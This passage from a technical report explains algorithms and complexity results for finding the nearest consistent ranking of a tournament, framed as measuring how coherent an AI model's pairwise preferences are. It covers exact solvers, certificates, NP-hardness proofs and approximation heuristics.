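Most of the constraints never affect the solution, though, so a program can add them as needed. *Arcee* (2024), another program for the network-drawing task, starts with no triad constraints, solves the problem, adds only the constraints that the solution breaks, and solves again. The program in *PACE Solver Description* does this with the relaxation and also removes constraints that no longer affect the solution. When progress slows, it looks for constraints from a more complicated family, the Möbius-ladder inequalities, which every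 ranking satisfies but some fractional solutions don't. If these don't help enough, it branches.

### What sizes have been solved, and how noise affects them

Published results vary widely because the difficulty of computing the exact distance depends on both the number of options and how closely the data follow some ranking. Most of these results come from work on Kemeny's rule, so they concern the weighted distance.

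Davenport and Kalagnanam tested this dependence. They started from a hidden ranking and generated voters who agreed with it on each pair with a fixed probability, then solved 500 problems at each setting. With 15 options, computing time fell steeply as agreement rose, and above 70% agreement their program solved most problems without search. More voters made the problems easier when agreement was high but harder when it was low, and they had no explanation for the second effect.

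They also tried 50 options, using a quick greedy ranking and a lower bound based on cycles. When the ranking's distance matched the bound, the ranking was optimal. With 25 voters this happened for most problems above 70% agreement, but with five voters it required about 90%. If voters err independently, the majority is wrong on a similar share of pairs at both thresholds, about 2% with 25 voters and 1% with five, so the difficulty seems to depend on the noise left in the majorities. If an AI model's errors are independent across repeated answers, collecting more answers could likewise make the majority graph both more reliable and easier to solve.

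Ali and Meila compared 104 algorithms and combinations of algorithms on 49 datasets. For 50 options and 100 rankings with almost no agreement, the integer programme took about 20 seconds on eight processor cores. Their largest problems combined results from four search engines for 37 queries, with 275 to 348 web pages per query. For all 37 queries, the linear relaxation alone reached the optimal objective value.

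The same may not hold for an AI model's graph with 300 options. Ali and Meila took each engine's top 100 results and added the other engines' pages below them in random order. Each engine therefore ranks every page in its top 100 above all the added pages, which leaves much order in the combined data even when the engines disagree. A model that answers every pair separately need not show this pattern. Four voters can also tie 2–2, and Davenport and Kalagnanam observe that problems without ties are harder.

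Some data allow a much faster exact method. Liu, Chen and Yan consider comparisons in which each option has a position in a plane, and two options' positions determine the log-odds that one beats the other (the logarithm of its probability of winning divided by its probability of losing). Such comparisons can contain cycles, but if each arrow's weight is the size of its log-odds, sorting the options by angle gives the best ranking, after adding one extra point to mark where to cut the circle. For 18 options with known positions, this method was about 8,400 times faster than the subset table.

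Real comparisons fit the pattern only roughly. In 3,600 sets of comparisons by AI judges, each covering seven AI systems, the plane accounted for 89% of the variation in log-odds, measured by squared size. Sorting by angle therefore only approximates the optimum for these data, and Liu, Chen and Yan used the subset table to find it exactly.

An exact answer for the majority graph may also not be exact for the weighted graph, so the experimenter has to choose the graph before the algorithm. In 2,000 random cases of this planar kind at each size, the best unweighted ranking was not the best weighted ranking in 15% of cases with four options and 64% with 32.

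### When the distance itself is small

A model may compare 200 options and contradict a ranking on only a few pairs. The subset table would be far too large to compute, but a method whose running time depends mainly on the distance can still find the exact distance.

The simplest exact search finds a cyclic triad and tries reversing each of its three arrows in a separate branch. Any nearest ranking contradicts at least one of these arrows, so at least one branch moves a step closer to it. For a distance of k, the search needs at most about 3ᵏ branches, which is 59,049 for a distance of 10 and about 200 trillion for 30.

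Alon, Lokshtanov and Saurabh found a much faster method in 2009. It colours the options at random, using a number of colours proportional to √k. After enough attempts, some colouring gives different colours to the two ends of every arrow that needs reversing. The options of each colour then already form a ranking, and the program only has to merge these rankings. It records how many options it has taken from the top of each ranking, which requires far fewer entries than a table of all subsets. Apart from factors polynomial in the number of options, the running time is $k^{O(\sqrt{k})}$, where $O(\sqrt{k})$ means at most a constant times $\sqrt{k}$.

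Karpinski and Schudy (2010), in *Faster Algorithms for Feedback Arc Set Tournament, Kemeny Rank Aggregation*, reduced this to $2^{O(\sqrt{k})}$ with a method that also handles weights. The method starts by sorting the options by number of losses. The resulting ranking contradicts C arrows, where C is at most five times the number the best ranking contradicts. If this ranking and a nearest ranking order a pair differently, one of them contradicts the arrow between the two options. Each contradicts at most C arrows, so they differ on at most 2C pairs.

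From this, Karpinski and Schudy prove that every nearest ranking places option v within

$$r(v) = 4\sqrt{2C} + 2b(v)$$

positions of its starting place, where b(v) is the number of contradicted arrows that touch v. The last step is the subset recurrence, restricted to subsets that respect these limits.

In the earlier example with 100 options, only the last option's win over the first breaks the order. Sorting by losses, with ties left in list order, gives C = 1. Most options can then move at most five places, and the first and last at most seven. This reduces the bound on the number of subsets from 2¹⁰⁰ to 100 × 2¹², or about 410,000.

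But the limits widen quickly. If the starting ranking contradicts 50 arrows, every option can move at least 40 places in either direction, which rules out very little in a set of 50 options. Even a small share of contradicted arrows can mean a large distance. With 200 options, a share of 2% is a distance of 398. At a fixed share, the distance grows with the square of the number of options, so its square root grows in proportion to the number of options. The guarantee is then also exponential in the number of options, like the 2ⁿ of the full subset table. These algorithms therefore suit data with a few isolated contradictions rather than a steady rate of noise.

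Two simple rules can shrink the problem before any of these methods starts. The versions here are for an unweighted tournament, while Karpinski and Schudy use weighted versions.

- Remove any option that lies on no cyclic triad. Everything that beats it also beats everything it beats, so its place in the ranking is settled.
- Take any upper bound U on the distance. If an arrow lies on more than U cyclic triads, reverse it and lower U by one. Triads that share one arrow have no other arrow in common, so leaving that arrow alone would require more than U other reversals.

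In the 100-option example, list order gives U = 1, and the arrow from the last option to the first lies on 98 cyclic triads. Applying the second rule reverses that arrow and leaves no cycles, so the distance is 1 and no search is needed.

Repeating the rules until neither applies leaves a core in which every option lies on at least one cyclic triad and no arrow lies on more than U. If the core's distance is D, a nearest ranking contradicts D arrows, and every cyclic triad contains at least one of them. Every option in the core is therefore either an end of one of these D arrows or the third option in a triad containing one. Each arrow has two ends and lies on at most U triads, so the core has at most D(U + 2) options, however many there were at the start. Bessy and colleagues later found rules that reduce this bound to a number proportional to the distance.

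Reduction also helps in practice. Betzler, Bredereck and Niedermeier, in *Partial Kernelization for Rank Aggregation*, used reduction rules to find optimal rankings for real web-search and sports data with more than 100 candidates. *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules* (2025) describes rules that settle the order of individual pairs in advance. Each settled pair leaves fewer options to consider for the next, so testing gets faster as more pairs are settled.

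### Certifying an answer

Because a program may contain a mistake, a proof that someone else can check is useful. The easy half of the proof is a ranking with its list of contradicted arrows, which shows that the distance is no larger than the length of the list. The other half has to show that no ranking contradicts fewer arrows.

A set of cycles with no arrows in common gives a lower bound on the distance. Every ranking contradicts at least one arrow on each cycle, and these arrows are all different because the cycles share none. So if there are three such cycles, the distance is at least 3.

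For the circular example, the ranking 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 contradicts three arrows: 3 → 0, 4 → 0 and 4 → 1. The matching cycles are

- 0 → 1 → 3 → 0
- 2 → 4 → 0 → 2
- 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 1

Together the cycles use each of the ten arrows exactly once. The distance is at most 3 because of the ranking and at least 3 because of the cycles, so it is 3. A reader can check this by hand in a minute, without relying on software.

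The cycle of four options is needed here because triads alone prove only that the distance is at least 2. Each cyclic triad in this graph uses two of the five arrows that skip over an option, so at most two triads can be chosen without any two sharing an arrow. Davenport and Kalagnanam use only triads for their lower bound, which makes it easier to calculate but sometimes weaker.

The method also works with whole-number weights. A cycle can then count more than once, as long as no arrow appears more often than its weight. In the earlier four-option example, the arrows of the one cyclic triad have margins of 4, 4 and 2. Counting that triad twice proves that the weighted distance is at least 2, and the ranking A, B, C, D achieves a distance of exactly 2.

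Song, Yang and Zang (2026), in *Tournament Ranking*, put this bound in order with the others:

$$\text{disjoint cycles} \;\le\; \text{linear relaxation} \;\le\; \text{reversal distance}.$$

Their relaxation has one constraint per cycle. For every tournament with five options, the two ends of the chain are equal whatever the whole-number weights, so a certificate like the one above always exists. The same holds for larger tournaments that avoid four particular patterns. Song and colleagues give algorithms that find both the distance and the cycles for these tournaments. The guaranteed running times, proportional to n⁹ and n⁷, are mostly of theoretical interest.

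Other tournaments may have no such certificate, and Bessy and colleagues proved that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete. A tournament whose share is above a third never has one, because each cycle uses at least three arrows. We can instead give each cycle a fraction, so that the fractions of the cycles through any arrow add up to at most 1. The sum of all the fractions is still a lower bound on the distance, and the largest such sum equals the bound from Song and colleagues' relaxation. If this bound is still below the distance, a full proof has to include the solver's branches, with a lower bound for each.

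Many commercial solvers work with approximate decimals, which can cause rounding errors. If a bound that should be exactly 41 comes out as 41.0000001, rounding it up gives a false bound of 42. A sensible program allows a small tolerance before rounding and recounts the final ranking's contradictions in whole numbers. *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules* avoids these errors by using only whole-number arithmetic. For groups of up to about 25 options, the subset table offers an independent check.

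If the solver runs out of time, the true distance still lies between its lowest remaining bound and the distance to its best ranking. For 50 options, bounds of 118 and 123 put the reversal share between 9.6% and 10.0%, which is often precise enough.

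## Why exact computation is hard in general

Every exact method described so far becomes impractically slow on some graphs. A series of proofs that the reversal distance is NP-hard to compute is strong evidence that any other exact method would too. The proofs deal with a yes-or-no version of the problem: given a tournament and a number k, does some ranking contradict at most k arrows?

A yes answer is easy to check by taking the ranking that proves it and counting the arrows it contradicts. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where every yes has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Most researchers expect that no polynomial-time method exists for NP-hard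 problems, but nobody has proved this.

Solving the yes-or-no version a few times is enough to find the exact distance. With 50 options the distance is between 0 and 612, so a program can first check whether it is at most 306, then halve the remaining range with each check, and find the exact number within ten checks.

### From general graphs to tournaments

The usual way to prove a problem hard is a reduction, a fast procedure that translates any example of a known hard problem into an example of the new one. The proof for general directed graphs, where some pairs may have no arrow, dates from Richard Karp's 1972 paper on reductions. In *The Minimum Feedback Arc Set Problem is NP-hard for Tournaments* (2007), Charbit, Thomassé and Yeo credit the result to Karp and Eugene Lawler.

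Problems that are hard for general graphs can be easier for tournaments, which are a special case. For example, deciding whether a general graph has a path of arrows that visits each option exactly once is NP-complete, but every tournament has such a path. Jørgen Bang-Jensen and Carsten Thomassen conjectured in 1992 that finding the reversal distance stays hard for tournaments, and the question remained open for more than a decade.

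In 2005, Nir Ailon, Moses Charikar and Alantha Newman used a reduction that relies on random choices to prove a result slightly weaker than NP-hardness for tournaments. According to the abstract of Ailon's talk in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Computer Science/Discrete Mathematics Seminar I*, the problem has no polynomial-time algorithm on tournaments unless NP is contained in BPP, the class of problems that fast programs can solve using random choices, with a small chance of error.

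Three proofs that did not use randomness soon followed. *Computing Slater Rankings Using Similarities Among Candidates* (Conitzer, 2005) started from a problem about logical formulas. *Ranking tournaments* (Alon, 2006) and a paper by Charbit and colleagues replaced the random choices with fixed patterns. Charbit and colleagues learned only after submitting their paper that Alon had submitted a similar one six months earlier.

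### The main reduction

The version by Charbit and colleagues is the simplest to follow. It starts with a general directed graph G that has n points and at most one arrow between any two of them. The aim is to build a tournament T whose distance determines the distance of G.

1. Replace each point with a block of k copies. Within a block, earlier copies beat later ones.
2. If G has an arrow from u to v, every copy of u beats every copy of v. This makes k² arrows.
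3. If G has no arrow between u and v, draw the k² arrows between their blocks in a balanced pattern, chosen so that every ranking contradicts almost exactly half of them.

If m pairs in G have no arrow, the distance of the tournament is

$$D(T) = k^2 D(G) + \frac{m k^2}{2} \pm 2m k^{5/3}.$$

The first term comes from the arrows in step 2. Placing whole blocks in the order of a nearest ranking of G contradicts k²D(G) of these arrows, and splitting up the blocks can't reduce that number. If we choose one copy at random from each block, the step 2 arrows among the chosen copies form a copy of G, so any ranking contradicts at least D(G) of them. Each step 2 arrow has a 1/k² chance of being among the chosen copies, so the ranking contradicts at least k²D(G) step 2 arrows in total.

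The other two terms come from the balanced pattern. Charbit and colleagues label the k copies in each block with the subsets of a small set, so k is a power of two. The arrow between two copies in different blocks points one way if their subsets share an even number of elements and the other way if they share an odd number. Any two copies in one block then have the same result against exactly half of the copies in the other block. This balance is why every ranking contradicts at least k²/2 − 2k^(5/3) of the k² arrows. A ranking and its reverse together contradict each arrow exactly once, so no ranking contradicts more than k²/2 + 2k^(5/3).

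To recover D(G), subtract mk²/2 from D(T), divide by k² and round to the nearest whole number. This works if the error is less than 1/2 after the division. There are fewer than n²/2 missing pairs, so the error before dividing is below n²k^(5/3), and afterwards it is below

$$\frac{n^2 k^{5/3}}{k^2} = \frac{n^2}{k^{1/3}}.$$

The error grows more slowly with k than the signal does, so enough copies make it negligible by comparison. Charbit and colleagues take k to be at least 64n⁶, which puts the error below 1/4. This k is still about a fixed power of n, so the translation takes polynomial time.

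Suppose G is a ring of four points with no diagonals, and all its arrows run the same way round. Its distance is 1, and two pairs are missing. With k = 4,096 copies of each point, k² is 16,777,216, and the tournament's distance is within 4,194,304 of 2k², which is 33,554,432. Subtracting k² for the two missing pairs and dividing by k² gives a number between 0.75 and 1.25, which rounds to 1, the distance of G.

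Alon builds the balanced pattern from square numbers in modular arithmetic and gets a smaller error. With n⁴ copies of each point, one more reversal in the original graph adds n⁸ to the total, while the error grows only like n^7.5 times a logarithm. So even estimating the distance of a tournament with N options to within N^1.99 reversals is NP-hard. Good approximations are still possible in relative terms. *How to rank with few errors* (Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy, 2006) gives a polynomial-time method for getting within any fixed percentage of the true distance.

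### The distance, a nearest ranking and the winner

An experimenter may want the distance itself, a nearest ranking, or the answer to whether a particular option comes first in some nearest ranking. A program that computes distances can do all three. The subset table's reasoning about last place works for first place too, so an option v tops some nearest ranking exactly when

$$D(T) = D(T \text{ without } v) + \#\{\text{options that beat } v\}.$$

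To build a nearest ranking, the program finds an option that satisfies this equation, puts it first, removes it and repeats. For 50 options this takes at most 1,275 further distance calculations, and usually far fewer.

The winner question is even harder in one sense, because it is not obviously in NP. A ranking that contradicts at most k arrows proves that the distance is at most k, but a ranking with v on top doesn't prove that v tops a *nearest* ranking, since some other ranking might contradict fewer arrows.

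Lampis proved that the winner question is complete for a class called parallel access to NP, meaning that it belongs to the class and is as hard as anything in it. The class contains the problems that a fast program can solve with a helper that instantly answers any NP question, provided the program writes out all its questions before it sees an answer. For the winner question, the program asks, for every k, whether the distance of T is at most k and whether the distance of T without v is at most k. The answers give both distances in the equation. If the winner question were in NP, a hierarchy of complexity classes that most researchers believe are distinct would collapse.

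An exact solver usually returns one nearest ranking even when several tie. In the earlier circular example, five rankings tie and each has a different option on top, so it would be a mistake to call the first option in the solver's output the model's favourite. Checking for this with the equation takes one more distance calculation per option.

Checking that a given ranking is nearest is also hard. Madarasi (2026), in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*, proves that this problem is coNP-complete, so it is among the hardest problems whose *no* answers are easy to check. Here, a closer ranking proves that the answer is no. If every nearest ranking also had a short proof that it was nearest, NP and coNP would be the same class, which is widely doubted. This is why a full certificate sometimes has to include all of the solver's branches.

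### Majority graphs built from a few rankings

Pooling just a few rankings by majority vote might produce only easy tournaments. Enough rankings can produce any tournament. The standard construction, from 1953, uses two rankings for each pair of options, or 2,450 for 50 options. With a fixed number of rankings, many tournaments are impossible. In *Tournaments determined by three and five voters*, Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan (2026) report that three rankings can produce every tournament with up to seven options, but not every one with eight. For five rankings, the smallest impossible tournament has between 13 and 22 options.

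The problem is easy for two rankings, since either one is itself a nearest ranking to the pair. Researchers had shown by 2001 that Kemeny's rule is NP-hard for any fixed even number of rankings from four upwards, and *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting* later extended this to odd numbers from seven upwards. In July 2026, Madarasi and Peters independently proved in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters* that it is also NP-hard for three rankings, which implies the same for five. In both proofs, the rankings split 2–1 on every pair of items, so all the margins are equal and the result also applies to the unweighted distance.

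An AI model, GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, discovered the reduction presented in Peters's paper. It worked for about four hours, starting from a more complicated proof for five rankings that it had also found. Peters and AI models then simplified the argument and formalised it in Lean, a language for writing proofs so that a computer can check each step.

The reduction starts from the problem of dividing the points of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. It represents each point by six blocks of options, A to F. Earlier letters beat later ones, except that D beats A, E beats B and F beats C. If each block is treated as a single option, the distance is 3, and exactly two rankings achieve it: A, B, C, D, E, F and D, A, E, B, F, C. Which of the two is used shows which group the point belongs to. The blocks are so large that departing from these two rankings always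 adds more reversals than it removes. Each edge also gets two extra options, which lower the total number of reversals by the number of options in one block if the edge's two points are in different groups. The reversal distance therefore gives the largest possible number of edges between the groups.

This matters for AI models when an experimenter pools answers across different wordings of the questions. Even if each of three wordings gives a coherent ranking, finding the distance from their majority graph to the nearest coherent ranking is NP-hard in general. If the answers to any one wording contain cycles, the limits on which majority graphs a few rankings can produce no longer apply.

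The problem is easy when the rankings agree strongly enough. Any ranking agrees with at most two of the three arrows in a cyclic triad, so the average support for those arrows can't exceed two thirds. The majority graph therefore has no cycles if more than two thirds of the rankings agree on every pair. Madarasi shows that this threshold is sharp. For example, if at least seven of ten coherent wordings are guaranteed to agree on every pair, the distance is zero, but the problem is still NP-complete if only six are.

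### Structures that make exact ranking easy

Finding the nearest ranking is still easy for some tournaments with many cycles. A module is a set of options such that each outside option either beats all of them or loses to all of them. Lampis gives a lemma from Conitzer's work showing that, when the options divide into modules, some nearest ranking keeps each module's options next to each other. A program can then rank the options inside each module separately and rank the modules as single, weighted options.

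Suppose 12 options form three modules of four, with the first module beating the second, the second beating the third and the third beating the first. An exhaustive search would check all 479,001,600 rankings of the 12 options. A search that uses the modules would check 24 rankings inside each module and 6 rankings of the modules, or 78 in total.

But a single stray answer can break a module. Two options out of 50 form a module only if the model gives them both the same result against each of the other 48. An AI model that answers each pair separately is unlikely to do this often, unless the options fall into very clear groups.

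Comparisons that follow positions in a plane are another easy case. Liu, Chen and Yan note that earlier researchers had found an exact method for the unweighted distance in this case, with a running time proportional to n². As with modules, the guarantee applies only if the structure holds exactly.

### What this means for 6 or 50 options

NP-hardness concerns how the difficulty of the worst cases grows as the number of options increases without limit. It doesn't determine the number of options at which exact computation becomes impractical, or whether any particular graph is difficult. With six options, a computer can try all 720 rankings almost instantly, whatever the answers are. The exact methods above can often solve cases with 50 options and few cycles, and sometimes cases with 50 options and very noisy answers.

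The proofs also use graphs far larger than those in a typical experiment. With the block size that Charbit and colleagues use, a general graph with only five points becomes a tournament of about 84 million options. Smaller tournaments are not necessarily easy, though, and a solver may still run out of time on a few hundred options with noisy preferences.

A long running time also does not show that a model is especially incoherent. If each of the three modules above is internally coherent, the distance is 16 out of 66 comparisons, or 24%, and can be computed by hand. A larger graph may take a solver hours even if its distance is a much smaller share of its comparisons.

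## Approximating the distance for large sets of options

When an exact method would take too long, a heuristic (a fast method that may miss the best ranking) can still find a good one. The number of arrows this ranking contradicts is an upper bound on the reversal distance, so a heuristic can make a model look less coherent than it is, but not more coherent.

Low reversal counts are easier to trust than high ones. If a crude method finds a ranking that fits 98% of a model's choices, the reversal share is at most 2%. If the best ranking it finds fits only 80%, the choices may be that incoherent, or the method may have missed a much better ranking. To tell which, an experimenter needs a guarantee on how far the method's result can be from the best one, or a lower bound on the reversal share for that data.

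### Two kinds of guarantee

A multiplicative guarantee limits the count to a fixed multiple of the true distance, such as three or five times. An additive guarantee limits it to the true distance plus a fixed share of all comparisons. For 200 options, which make 19,900 comparisons, these guarantees allow the following maximum counts:

| True distance | Factor 3 | Factor 5 | Additive error of 1% |
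|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 199 |
| 10 | 30 | 50 | 209 |
| 200 | 600 | 1,000 | 399 |
| 4,000 | 9,950 | 9,950 | 4,199 |

In the last row, the factors of 3 and 5 alone would allow counts of up to 12,000 and 20,000, but taking the better of a ranking and its reverse already caps the count at 9,950. A factor of 3 therefore does not lower this cap once the true share reaches a sixth, nor does a factor of 5 once it reaches a tenth.

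The additive guarantee is too loose to be useful when the distance is near zero, because it allows an error of 199 contradictions even for a perfectly coherent model. A method with any multiplicative guarantee, by contrast, must find a perfect ranking if one exists.

A multiplicative guarantee also gives a lower bound on the distance. If a method guaranteed to be within a factor of 5 of the true distance returns a ranking that contradicts 600 arrows, the true distance is at least 120.

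### Sorting by wins

The simplest heuristic is to sort the options by how many comparisons each one wins. Coppersmith, Fleischer and Rudra prove in *Ordering by weighted number of wins gives a good ranking* that this ranking contradicts at most five times as many arrows as the best ranking.

For the proof, let ℓ(v) be the number of options that beat v, and let r(v) be the number that a ranking puts above v.

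1. If a ranking fits every answer, r(v) equals ℓ(v) for every option. Each contradicted arrow raises one option's losses by one and lowers another's by one. A ranking that contradicts C arrows therefore satisfies
$$\sum_v |r(v) - \ell(v)| \le 2C.$$
2. Sorting by losses makes this sum as small as possible. The sum is at most 2D for a nearest ranking, where D is the true distance, so it is also at most 2D for the sorted one.
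3. It follows that the options move at most 4D places in total between the two rankings.
4. The number of pairs that two rankings order differently is never more than the total number of places moved. The sorted ranking therefore contradicts at most D + 4D = 5D arrows.

In the A-to-E example, the options win 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 comparisons. Breaking both ties alphabetically gives the nearest ranking, which has one contradiction, but breaking them the other way gives B, A, C, E, D, which has three. Trying several ways of breaking ties is therefore worthwhile, but it can't improve the guarantee, because Coppersmith and colleagues construct tournaments for which the ratio approaches 5 no matter how ties are broken. These tournaments group the options into blocks, with a few arrows between nearby blocks that change the win counts just enough that sorting reverses most of each block.

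The first two steps of the proof also give a lower bound that is very easy to compute. With the options sorted by losses, the bound is half the sum of the absolute differences between r(v) and ℓ(v). For the A-to-E answers, the differences are 1, 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the bound is 1, which equals the actual distance. In the circular example, where each of five options beats the next two, every option has two losses. The differences are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2, so the bound is 3, which also equals the actual distance.

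This bound can also be far too low, because very different graphs can have the same win counts. Ghosh, Kuchlous and colleagues (2026) show this with two tournaments in *The Power of the Score Sequence of a Tournament*. The first is the earlier 100-option example, in which list order fits every answer except the last option's win over the first. The second reverses every arrow on the cycle that runs down the whole list and back to the top. Each option gains one win and loses another, so the win counts don't change, but every option except the last now loses to the one just below it.

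The distance is 1 in the first graph and 49 in the second. In the second graph, the ranking 2, 1, 4, 3 and so on contradicts 49 arrows, and no ranking contradicts fewer, because the graph contains 49 cyclic triads that share no arrows. Both graphs have the same win counts, so sorting by wins, with ties in list order, gives the same ranking for both. That ranking contradicts 99 arrows in the second graph. The number of cyclic triads also depends only on the win counts and is 98 in both graphs, so neither the win counts nor the number of cyclic triads can distinguish the two models.

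With repeated answers, an option's wins can be counted in two ways. The Copeland method counts the pairs on which the option has the majority, while the other method adds up all the individual answers in its favour. *Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem* (Phung and Hamel, 2026) reports that the Copeland method has the weaker guarantee for weighted tournaments, a factor of 9 rather than 5, but usually gives better rankings in experiments. The Copeland factor improves to 4 if the votes come from complete rankings.

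These factors apply to the per-answer distance, which includes the minority answers that every ranking must contradict. Suppose a model picks A over B in 6 of 10 answers, A over C in 6 of 10, and B over C in all 10. The majority graph is coherent, with the ranking A, B, C. But B has 14 answers in its favour and A has 12, so sorting by total answers gives B, A, C. That ranking contradicts 10 answers and the best ranking contradicts 8, which is well within a factor of 5. Weighted by margins, however, its distance is 2, while the true distance is 0. An experimenter who wants the distance of the majority graph should sort by majority wins.

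The guarantees also require every pair to have an answer. Suppose the only recorded arrows are A → B, B → C, C → D and C → E. These answers are coherent, but ranking by wins would put C first instead of third, because C has the most. For general directed graphs, the best factor that Coppersmith and colleagues cite grows with the number of options n, in proportion to log n × log log n.

### Random-pivot sorting

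*Aggregating Inconsistent Information* (Ailon, Charikar and Newman, 2008) adapts quicksort, a standard sorting method, to answers that may contain cycles. The program picks one option at random as the pivot, then puts the options that beat the pivot above it and the options that lose to it below. It repeats these steps within each group until no group has more than one option.

For the A-to-E answers, the first pivot decides everything, because the groups it leaves are already coherent.

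| First pivot | Above the pivot | Below the pivot | Final ranking | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | E | B, C, D | E, A, B, C, D | 3 |
| B | A | C, D, E | A, B, C, D, E | 1 |
| C | A, B | D, E | A, B, C, D, E | 1 |
| D | A, B, C | E | A, B, C, D, E | 1 |
| E | B, C, D | A | B, C, D, E, A | 3 |

Each pivot is equally likely, so the mean is 9/5 = 1.8, while the true distance is 1. On any tournament, the mean is at most three times the true distance.

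The proof assigns each contradiction to a cyclic triad. The ranking always agrees with the answers that involve a pivot, so it can contradict an arrow x → y only if some pivot puts x below it and y above it. That pivot beats x, x beats y, and y beats the pivot, so the three form a cyclic triad.

For each cyclic triad t, let p(t) be the chance that the program picks one of its three options as a pivot while all three are still in the same group. When this happens, the ranking contradicts the arrow between the other two options. The expected number of contradictions is therefore the sum of p(t) over all cyclic triads.

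Each of the three options is equally likely to be that pivot, so the triad causes each of its arrows to be contradicted with probability p(t)/3. A pivot can separate the two ends of an arrow only once, so at most one triad can cause that arrow to be contradicted in any run. The values of p(t)/3 for all triads containing a given arrow therefore add up to at most 1.

Now take a nearest ranking. It contradicts at least one arrow on every cyclic triad. If each triad places a weight of p(t)/3 on one such arrow, no arrow carries more than 1 in total, so the weights add up to at most D. This gives

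$$\sum_t \frac{p(t)}{3} \le D \qquad\text{and so}\qquad \text{expected contradictions} = \sum_t p(t) \le 3D.$$

In the example, each of the three triads has p(t) = 3/5, because only the first pivot can be one of the triad's options while all three are still together. These probabilities sum to 9/5, which matches the table.

The factor cannot be lower for this method. If the example has n options instead of five, starting with the first or last option as the pivot gives n − 2 contradictions and starting with any other gives 1, so the mean is 3(n − 2)/n, or 2.94 with 100 options. But 98 of those 100 starting pivots give the exact distance, and the chance that two separate runs both miss it is 0.04%. An experimenter should therefore run the program many times and keep the best ranking rather than average the results.

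Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy report that Ailon and colleagues lowered the expected factor to 2.5 with a more elaborate randomised method. Coppersmith and colleagues describe a version by van Zuylen that chooses each pivot using the linear relaxation instead of randomness, and keeps the factor of 3. *Deterministic Pivoting Algorithms for Constrained Ranking and Clustering Problems* covers such methods for both ranking and clustering. With repeated answers, running the random version on the majority graph gives a factor of 5 for the per-answer distance.

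### A greedy method and single moves

In 1993, Peter Eades, Xuemin Lin and William Smyth published another fast heuristic, which builds the ranking from both ends. At least one set of published scores for AI models was computed with it. Later work on worst cases, such as *Upper bounds on minimum size of feedback arc set of directed multigraphs* (2024), cites it.

1. If some remaining option beats no other remaining option, put it in the lowest free place and remove it.
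2. If no remaining option beats some option, put that option in the highest free place and remove it.
3. If neither kind exists, take the option with the largest number of wins minus losses among those that remain, and put it in the highest free place.

In a tournament, the third step picks the option with the most wins against the remaining ones, so the method sorts options by wins and recounts after every removal. For the A-to-E answers, A and B tie at the start. Choosing A gives the nearest ranking, while choosing B leads to two or three contradictions, depending on how the program breaks later ties.

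The method finds a perfect ranking whenever one exists, even if some pairs are missing, but its general guarantee is weak. If each pair has at most one arrow, the ranking contradicts at most m/2 − n/6 arrows, where m is the number of arrows and n is the number of options. With 200 options and an arrow for every pair, that limit is about 9,917 of 19,900 arrows. A high score from this method alone is therefore poor evidence that a model is incoherent.

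Moving options one at a time can improve the result of any of these methods. If option u moves down the list, the number of contradictions falls by

$$\#\{\text{passed options that beat } u\} - \#\{\text{passed options that } u \text{ beats}\},$$

and the reverse holds for a move up. A program can keep a running total as it slides an option along the list, so finding the best place for one option takes about n steps. One round over 200 options takes about 40,000 steps, which is almost instant.

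Suppose random-pivot sorting has returned E, A, B, C, D, with three contradictions. Moving E down past A adds one contradiction, but then moving it past B, C and D removes three. The program should therefore try each option at every position in the list. A program that only swaps neighbours would stop immediately, because every such swap in this ranking adds a contradiction.

A search that uses longer moves can get stuck too. Suppose B beats A, C beats B, D beats C, A beats C and D, and B beats D. The ranking A, C, B, D contradicts two arrows, and no single move lowers that number, but the ranking B, A, D, C contradicts only one. Putting B first leaves the count at two, and moving D ahead of C then gives the better ranking. Accepting some moves that leave the count unchanged, or starting again from many different rankings, makes getting stuck less likely but doesn't rule it out.

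Other heuristics use more of the structure in the answers. Phung and Hamel first look for pairs whose order is provably the same in every best ranking. Their greedy version accepts further pairs without proof and builds a ranking around them. These rankings were optimal in a large share of their test cases.

Sorting by angle is exact when positions in a plane determine the log-odds, and it can be used as a heuristic when a plane fits only roughly. Liu, Chen and Yan prove that its error in weighted distance is at most the total size of the log-odds that the plane leaves unexplained, so the guarantee depends on the data rather than on a fixed factor. In the sets of AI-judge comparisons whose majorities contained a cyclic triad, the method's shortfall from the best ranking was 44% smaller than the shortfall of Borda's method, which adds up the support for each option. Each set had only seven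 options, so the advantage may be different for hundreds.

### Getting within any percentage of the true distance

Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy's polynomial-time method combines constant-factor and additive guarantees, and can come within any fixed percentage of the true distance. It starts with a constant-factor method, such as sorting by wins, then moves single options until no move helps. Next, it works through the list recursively, trying two approaches on each stretch. The first applies a method with a small additive error to the whole stretch. The second splits the stretch at a random point, solves the two parts separately and joins them. It keeps the better result.

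If a stretch contains many unavoidable contradictions, an additive error is proportionally small, so the first attempt is good enough. If it contains few, the current ranking is already close to a nearest coherent ranking, and a random split leaves most options on the correct side.

A few options may still end up on the wrong side, and a single one could add about as many contradictions as there are options. The earlier moves prevent this, because after them, moving the option to its place in the nearest ranking doesn't improve the current ranking. The opposite move doesn't improve the nearest ranking either. So about half the options between the two places beat it and half lose to it, and its exact position there hardly changes the number of contradictions.

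The method is a major theoretical result but not a practical program. Its additive step may make an error of at most βn² contradictions, where

$$\beta = \varepsilon^3 \cdot 9^{-\log_{3/2}(1/\varepsilon^2)/\varepsilon}$$

and ε sets the accuracy. Even for ε = 0.5, β is about 4 × 10⁻⁸. With 200 options the permitted error is then 0.0015 contradictions. Contradictions come in whole numbers, so the "approximate" step would have to find the exact distance. The permitted error reaches one contradiction only above 5,000 options. For ε = 0.1, β is below 10⁻¹¹¹. The running time also includes a term proportional to n⁶, and another that grows doubly exponentially as ε shrinks.

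The first half of the method, sorting options by wins and then moving them one at a time, is practical. Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy point out that it is the heuristic Slater and Alway created in 1961.

### When the model answers only some pairs

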